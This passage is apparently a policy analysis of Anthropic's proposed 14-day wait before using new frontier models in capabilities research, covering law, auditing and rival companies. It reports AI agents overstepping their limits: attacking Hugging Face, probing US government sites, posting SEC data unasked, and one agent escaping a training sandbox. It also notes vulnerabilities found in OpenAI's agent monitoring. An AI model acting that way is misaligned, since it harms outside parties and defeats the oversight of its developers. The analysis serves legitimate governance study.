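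Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how long alignment research will take. If it needs another year or two, a statutory wait combined with Amodei's other measures could provide a useful part of that time, but if it needs ten years, even a nine-month wait would only gain time for diplomacy. Current evidence cannot settle this, because researchers cannot yet test their methods on a superintelligent model. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer rules that an agency can tighten, but it also weakens any plan whose safety depends on the shorter estimate. Under Lifland's own plan, the United States would lose part of its lead without getting a deal if it paused and the talks dragged on.

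Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what else should slow AI. In September Amodei suggested both a cap on compute for capabilities research and capability thresholds. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down. Lifland still prefers a cap. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge whether safety has kept pace, which helps explain why it appeals to both.

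Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legal framework but does not share the optimism behind it. He strongly agrees that federal law should be a floor and that companies should stay liable for harm. He would let Congress override state laws on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas, where federal law already covers the same thing, though he sees more room for national rules on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels. He thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own, because companies' incentives are not aligned with safety.

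Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's belief that good choices can make the risks "very small". He says Amodei asserts this without much argument, and calls it a theory of alignment by operational excellence. He grants that careful engineering solves most problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. He also points out that a company trying to lead a "Race to the Top" also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. A statutory wait would partly answer that criticism, because it would slow Anthropic's rivals even if they wouldn't choose to follow its example.

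### If China does not wait

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which could use each new model to develop its successor immediately. Parekh reports that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to add up to a delay of roughly four months over the whole takeoff. If China were not delayed at all, that would use up between a third and two thirds of the American lead.

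Lifland and colleagues reply that China would lose time too. Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they can also steal American models and methods. If American progress slows, the models and methods they can copy or steal will be less advanced.

This reply works better for a limit on compute than for a waiting period. During a wait, a company can still train a stronger model but can't use it for certain research. A spy who stole the weights on the third day of a 60-day wait could use the model for AI research 57 days before its developer was allowed to. If the company released the model during the wait, foreign developers could begin distilling it immediately. A statutory wait therefore depends on good security, and Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run partly to protect its weights better.

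The American advantage in computing power is a stronger answer. Suppose an American company has five times as much compute for research as a Chinese rival and the same amount of research labour. Under the equation Tadepalli uses, the American company improves its methods about twice as fast (5^0.45 ≈ 2.06). If a 60-day wait holds it to 75% of its possible speed, as in the earlier example of a new model every 20 days, it still improves them about one and a half times as fast as its rival, so its lead keeps growing, though more slowly.

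The result changes if models improve very quickly. With a new model every five days, the same wait would slow the American company to less than a third of its possible speed. It would progress at about two thirds of the rate of a rival that had equally good models and used them immediately. A rival six months behind would not have equally good models, so the danger is smaller than that. Still, the danger would be greatest late in the takeoff, when safety researchers would most want the wait kept. An agency that could lengthen the wait but not shorten it would have no good response if the rival began to catch up.

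The compute advantage also has to last. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips alongside the speed limit, and Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed him on China all year. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei asks Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz has not read them in full but supports them from what he knows. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a wait of 60 to 90 days, as long as chips stay scarce in China and the weights stay secure. Assuming the lead would last through the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would be much riskier, which is why he considers a deal so important.

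### Where American law stands in December 2026

No American law makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research, and Amodei has published an outline, not a bill. Anthropic's proposals did not include the idea until recently. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for the government to be able to prevent or discourage companies from deploying models with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. The Decoder's summary of the framework lists requirements for a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days and at least one independent evaluator. Under the framework, Congress could override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict.

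In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) said the bill arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. Safety advocates were furious, and the company promised to revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left some things out partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were so new. He said the company was still working on "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Amodei proposed the waiting period six weeks later.

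Lawmakers have their own proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. By late July the two had a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, and Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft. Senator Maria Cantwell has also proposed a framework.

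None of these proposals appears to contain a waiting period. On 18 November, after all of them had appeared, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice and that the work had yet to produce bill text. He warned that if nobody developed workable mechanisms soon, policymakers would turn to a flawed one. Amodei's outline partly answers Leicht by specifying a mechanism and a number of days, but it leaves most of the legal definitions to whoever drafts the bill.

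Any bill will have to wait for the new Congress. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, when any bills it has not passed will expire. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules, which he would welcome.

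The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes a presidential order under which agencies would develop a classified test to identify the most capable models, and developers could then give the government confidential access for review. In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of these steps involves a wait. A compulsory wait for the leading companies would be hard to reconcile with Trump's statement to foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", reported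 in Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Existing state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. It doesn't require them to wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

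New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That fine would hardly deter a frontier company from breaking a 90-day wait. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties requires developers to wait a minimum time before using a new model internally.

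A state could still adopt a waiting period before Congress does. Parekh says Amodei intends his principles for state and foreign laws as well as federal ones, and wants the California and New York laws strengthened. Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but states led by both parties kept passing them. A California bill would need only the governor's signature, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco.

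## Who can check that Anthropic keeps the wait

Until a law requires a waiting period, the public has only Anthropic's word that it keeps the 14-day wait. Outsiders usually learn about a new model when it goes on sale, which may be months after the company's researchers started using it. Anthropic has not named anyone to check compliance.

To check that Anthropic kept the wait, an outsider would need to know whether a new model advanced the frontier, when its training ended, and who used it over the next 14 days and for what. They would then have to decide whether any of that work was capabilities research, which can be hard because some tasks serve both safety and capability.

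In September, before the wait existed, Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' pacing commitments. Companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could show to be true or false, and the science of loss-of-control risk is very young. The 14-day wait is easier to check than most safety promises, because an auditor can find out whether a research team used a certain model on a certain day without measuring risk. But the auditor still needs a definition of capabilities research, and Anthropic has not published one.

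### The evaluators inside the company

The people best placed to check are the embedded evaluators whom Amodei promised in September to admit. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

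Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. By Anthropic's own standard, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but the payment is a reason to give more weight to METR, which took no money for its autumn assessment.

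Embedded evaluators could see much of what they would need to check that Anthropic keeps the wait. Anthropic expects them to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company uses those models, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. However, Anthropic announced both arrangements before the wait, and it has not since said that checking the wait is part of anyone's job. Access like a risk assessment team's also might not include every research team's records.

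METR's autumn assessment gives some idea of what such a check would be like. Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. That would matter little in checking the wait, since an evaluator can learn who used a model without using it. A more serious problem is that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, because a breach could be hidden in whatever it withheld, even if that was only one team's activity for one week. Anthropic also dropped the planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, which would have overlapped with a check of the wait.

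Evaluators must also be able to publish what they find. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's autumn assessment, but METR could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The terms announced in October seem to narrow Anthropic's right to redact. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls within them.

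On those terms, METR could probably say publicly whether Anthropic had kept the wait, since it was free to share its highest-level conclusions in the autumn despite the redactions. The dates and usage figures behind that conclusion might stay secret, because Anthropic lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Readers would then have to trust METR, which is still much better than having to trust Anthropic's account of itself. According to Brinsa, McCandlish has acknowledged that the autumn redactions made METR's work harder to check.

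Anthropic has not said publicly whether it can withdraw METR's access, or how much notice it must give. It presumably can unless a contract prevents it, because no law requires the company to admit evaluators. Even an unpaid evaluator may therefore hesitate to criticise the company. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

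### Fixing the start date with a hash

Anyone checking the 14-day wait needs a reliable starting date, which a hash could supply. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight in a file of model weights gives a completely different string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string. Anthropic could therefore give an auditor the hash of a secret model without revealing anything about it.

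Hashing a model's weights takes little computing time. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a computer could hash in about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second.

Under Wang's proposal for delaying internal use, the wait begins when a developer files a model's hash with an auditor. Suppose Anthropic files one on 1 March. On 9 March, an evaluator finds a team using a model to write training code and calculates that model's hash. If the hash matches the one filed on 1 March, the team has broken the 14-day rule. If it matches one filed in January, the team is using an older model, as the rule allows. If the auditor has no record of it, Anthropic is using a model whose hash it never filed.

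A hash proves that a model existed by the filing date, but the model may be older. Anthropic could finish training on 1 March, use the model for research until 20 March and only then file the hash. Filing late would help the company only if it hid the earlier use, because a later filing also delays the end of the wait. The auditor therefore needs usage records as well as hashes.

A hash can also be too exact. Engineers often compress a finished model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed copy behaves almost identically but has a different hash, so a strict auditor would treat it as a new model and restart the 14 days. Anthropic could avoid this by filing the compressed copies with the original and letting the auditor repeat the compression to confirm that the results match.

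An auditor needs test scores to tell whether a model advances the frontier, because a hash can't show that. Those scores depend partly on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has pointed out that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. An auditor should test the new model and its predecessor in equally good harnesses. Otherwise a company could escape the wait by giving the new model a poor harness and reporting that it was no better than the old one.

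### What usage records could show

The record-keeping system that Larsen and Dean propose for their cap on compute would also suit a waiting period. A company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the time, the model and whether the results feed into training. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

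The invented log below shows how an auditor might use such records to check the wait, if Anthropic filed a new model's hash on 1 March.

| Date | Team | Model | Job | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Alignment | New | Testing the new model for deception | Allowed, because it is safety research |
| 6 March | Pretraining | Old | Running trial experiments for the successor | Allowed, because the old model is not subject to the wait |
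| 9 March | Pretraining | New | Writing code for the same experiments | Breach |
| 11 March | Alignment | New | Finding a fault in the training software, which the pretraining team fixes the next day | Unclear without a rule on sharing results |
| 16 March | Pretraining | New | Running trial experiments for the successor | Allowed, because the wait is over |

An auditor could check a random sample of sessions instead of reading them all. If one in a thousand of the new model's sessions broke the rule, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Recognising a violation is harder, because a researcher could evade the rule by describing an experiment as a safety test. Transcripts and knowledge of which team used the results would help the auditor tell the difference.

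The auditor would also have to sort jobs by Anthropic's rule, which depends on what the work is aimed at. Larsen and Dean instead count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot draw a crisp line and that there are many edge cases. An auditor who used their definition would flag the job of 11 March and much other safety research that Anthropic allows. The auditor could use those flags as a list of cases to ask about, but not as a count of breaches.

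Records are useful only if they are complete. Larsen and Dean warn that a company could obey a restriction on most of its chips while hiding or misreporting what it did with the rest. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the logs with the number of chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in 14 days, and its logged jobs and idle time should add up to that total. A 1% shortfall would equal 1,000 chips running for the whole two weeks.

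Checking a waiting period requires more complete records than checking a cap on compute. A 1% gap in the records would hardly matter for a cap that limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. It would matter much more for a waiting period, because 1,000 chips could run many copies of the new model, enough to give a research team a good deal of forbidden help.

A review at OpenAI suggests that a company may not know about every gap in its own monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

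Anthropic could make the auditor's job easier by blocking its capabilities teams from the new model for the whole 14 days. The auditor could then check a list of permissions and investigate the exceptions. Anthropic evidently has some control over who gets a model and when, since The Straits Times reports that it has pushed back the "full internal deployment" of one. The block would be stricter than the announced rule, which lets a capabilities researcher use the new model for security work or office documents. It also wouldn't prevent capabilities research by the safety teams, who would keep their access, and the auditor's check would miss it.

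### The rule's place in Anthropic's policies

An auditor also needs an agreed text to check against. For the 14-day wait, the public has Amodei's essay and McCandlish's statement that safety and security work is exempt. Neither is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, almost five months before the wait was announced. Amodei hopes to formalise the wait and Anthropic's other voluntary steps over time, but he gave no date. He also did not say whether the rule would go into the RSP, the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap (a published set of detailed safety goals) or another document.

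Putting the wait into the RSP would give employees a clearer way to report a breach. In March, Anthropic (2026) published an updated policy on reporting RSP violations. The policy protects staff from retaliation, adds reporting channels and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. Because the wait is not currently in the RSP, an employee who saw a pretraining team using a new model on the ninth day could report a broken promise, but probably not an RSP violation.

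Anthropic could also involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models, and it must approve the reviewers. If those reports covered the wait, the trust could request an outside review of the evidence.

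Neither the RSP nor the Roadmap would make the wait permanent, because Anthropic can change both. Anthropic calls the RSP a living document and promises to log every change to it. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions. The board of directors has traditionally had to approve changes to the RSP, in consultation with the trust, but no one outside the company's governance has had to. In April, Anthropic marked two of the Roadmap's goals as achieved and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. In October, it retired the goal on alignment audits.

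Anthropic has admitted breaking the RSP before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of model tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, but the longer interval shows that a company that writes its own rules can extend a deadline after missing it. A three-day delay would matter more in a 14-day wait, because it would be about a fifth of the period.

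### The February 2026 change

Anthropic has already dropped a much larger promise. Early versions of the RSP committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that unilateral commitment with a structure that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes the Roadmap and Risk Reports so that outsiders can judge its work.

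Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote its "voluntary framework" in response to what it had learned about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry. The policy had always allowed for revision, including when competitors made no similar commitments, so Anthropic broke no rule by changing it.

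GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, cautiously accepts this reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. GovAI values the Roadmap and Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

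In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the RSP does not require one. The delay to its next pretraining run is an example. But this freedom does not oblige Anthropic to pause, and someone checking on the company can only catch it breaking an obligation.

Critics treat Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause as evidence about the company's character. On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the wait, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the coalition accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the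 February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) presents the waiting periods as Amodei's attempt to address some of these concerns.

Anthropic's February argument could also justify ending the 14-day wait. If a rival used its own new models immediately and began to pull ahead, Anthropic could say that waiting alone only helped a less careful company. The pressure to end the wait would be weaker than the pressure to end the old commitment, though, because one wait delays progress by perhaps three to seven days, while the old commitment could have stopped training indefinitely.

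Anthropic's record suggests it is more likely to change the rule openly than to break it in secret. It announced the February change itself and disclosed its own lapses in 2024. But the public version of its August risk report is a reason for caution, because its statement about the speed-up from AI was accurate but misleading. A company could describe its compliance with the wait in the same way, by leaving out the doubtful cases.

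### What California law could add

If Anthropic put the wait in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, breaking it could become illegal. The law requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. As enacted, it allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The wait would fit in the part of the framework that covers internal use. Adding it to the RSP might not be enough, because Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the California law. The attorney general could enforce "we will not use the model for capabilities research for 14 days" much more easily than "we aim to allow time for study before such use".

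SB 53 would not stop Anthropic from dropping the wait later. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore shorten the wait to seven days and justify the change afterwards, without a penalty. A $1 million penalty for breaking the wait would be small for a company of Anthropic's size. The law does not specify whether two weeks of forbidden use would count as one violation or many, which could change the total considerably.

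SB 53 may already apply to false claims about the wait. It forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic announced that it had kept the wait when it knew it had not, the attorney general could argue that it had violated this ban, even though the wait is not in any framework. Anthropic would face less legal risk if it cut the wait short and said nothing. As a listed company, it could also face claims from investors over a knowingly false statement that mattered to its share price.

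California would still have to find out about the breach. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or give the attorney general routine access to a developer's logs, so a case would probably begin with an evaluator's report or an employee's complaint. The law protects employees who report violations to the authorities, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a pretraining engineer, who would be more likely to see a colleague use the new model too early, might not.

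## What waiting costs Anthropic, and what rival companies have done

When one company waits alone, only its own research slows, and its rivals catch up. Everyone shares any gain in safety, including the rivals that didn't wait. Each company might therefore prefer that all of them wait, yet refuse to go first.

How much a wait hurts a company in a race depends on the size of its lead. By Amodei's estimate, the gap between the leading American companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In the table, "a few months" means three, and the lead over Chinese companies is six months, the lower of his two figures.

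| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length as a share of a three-month lead over an American rival | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| Length as a share of a six-month lead over a Chinese rival | 8% | 33% | 50% |

The company loses less of its lead than these shares suggest, because research continues with the older model. If each new model makes research 30% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back just over three days. A company three months ahead of a rival that never waits but otherwise keeps pace could then wait about 27 times before the rival caught up. With 60-day waits it could do so only six times, and with 90-day waits only four. If each model doubled the speed of research, two 90-day waits would use up the lead. If its rivals don't wait, Anthropic can therefore sustain a 14-day wait much more easily than the longer one it wants the law to require.

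Scores that Anthropic published on 4 December allow a rough check on its lead over OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, released them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figures here come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report by 机器之心. On AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index, OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 176.4 in November. Anthropic had an internal model at 175.8 in August, which suggests a lead of about three months. The true lead is probably smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one, and it had no score for a stronger model that OpenAI was keeping in-house. If the lead is one month, three 60-day waits would add up to more than the whole lead.

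On the same measure, Anthropic's best internal model scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. If the 14-day wait had applied to the November model, capabilities researchers would have used the September model for two more weeks, and that model already outscored every Claude model on sale.

### The other measures in Amodei's essay

Amodei announced the wait alongside several larger measures, and some headlines ran them together as one "pause".

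| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | Training, other internal use, and research with older models | 14 days after training |
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for the next generation | Research on training methods and use of existing models | January at the earliest |
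| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Internal use and sales of existing models | When the classifiers that detect misuse improve |
| Staff transfers | Some of the people who build more capable models | Capabilities research by the remaining staff | No date given |

Constantin reports that Anthropic will use the pretraining delay, which will last at least six weeks, to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close together the American companies are. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but Lifland found through modelling that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The commercial cost could be greater, because customers may get the next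 generation up to six weeks later.

The release pause, which Eadicicco (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, has already delayed some launches. It costs Anthropic sales but lets the company keep using its best model itself, whereas the 14-day wait slows research without necessarily reducing sales. The November internal model is already 6.9 AECI points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. Fable 5.2 is only three points ahead of OpenAI's Astra by Anthropic's measure, so during a long pause OpenAI could have the best model on the market while Anthropic still had a better one internally.

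Anthropic began transferring staff before the announcement. Nolan reports that in recent months dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. Their moves are indefinite, and more than 100 others are now following. The transfers could slow capabilities research more than a 14-day wait does, depending on how large the remaining teams are and how much of the work AI can take over.

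### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after the essay appeared. Investors at least did not rush to sell on news that the company would train its next model later and hold back releases. This is some evidence that shareholders do not punish every delay, though Reuters had cited their demand for new models as one of the pressures on AI companies.

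The rise in the share price is very weak evidence of how investors view the 14-day wait. They learned of all the measures at once, and the wait is probably the least important of them commercially. Nolan also reports that rumours circulated over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours and some experts doubt them, but they could have moved the price. The shares had also been trading for only eleven days, too short a time to establish how much they normally move in a day, and an opening jump can disappear by the close.

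Even a lasting rise in the share price would not mean that Anthropic can wait without falling behind its competitors. A share price reflects expected profits, and investors may have welcomed Amodei's proposed law because it would slow those competitors too.

### What OpenAI has done instead

No other frontier company appears to have adopted a waiting period by 5 December. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's leap. OpenAI has instead taken the costly step of stopping some training after things went wrong.

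OpenAI's first halt came in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models and a new monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass that cost on to customers. By 18 August it had not restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, although smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had separately slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

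Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, it became the second of the leading companies to disclose a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It later said that, after an agent escaped a training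 sandbox, it had paused both training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

A two-week training pause probably slows a company down more than a 14-day wait, because the model under development stops improving. OpenAI's September pause also had an advantage over Anthropic's rule, because OpenAI tied its end to better safeguards rather than a date. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had misbehaved, while Anthropic's wait would apply even if nobody had noticed a problem, which is useful when the most worrying faults take weeks to appear.

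On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the two principles they propose. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier company to make the same commitment.

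Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes thinks the essay amounts to saying there are no limits. That is true for now, since nothing in the two principles would stop OpenAI from training a particular model tomorrow. But the essay does suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

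Anthropic's rule specifies how many days to wait but doesn't include a safety condition. OpenAI's proposal includes one but gives no numbers.

### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested how to measure the thresholds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

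Software calculates the loss by showing the model a passage it has not seen and recording the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the loss is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one half, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Lower perplexity also means better compression, because a computer needs fewer bits to store text that a model predicts well.

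Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. For example, the companies might agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they could show that their monitors caught nearly all sabotage attempts.

The measure is attractive because it sums up broad ability in one number and can still distinguish between models that get every question on a benchmark right. A company also knows the loss before reinforcement learning starts, so it could stop before a model learned to act as an agent. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

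Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but saw two obvious problems. Loss covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture". It also depends on the test text and how the software splits it into tokens, so it is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's November internal model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has a loss of 0.225, but that does not make Anthropic's model three times as good. To set a common limit, the companies would need a common test whose text they kept out of their training data.

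Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own losses or explain why it thought the metric was poor, and Kaplan did both four days later.

### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, companies could easily manipulate it, and a cap on pretraining could push them towards riskier methods.

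Models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. In the figures 机器之心 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 is far more capable because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

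A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Conversely, METR found that OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, without a comparable acceleration in general capability scores.

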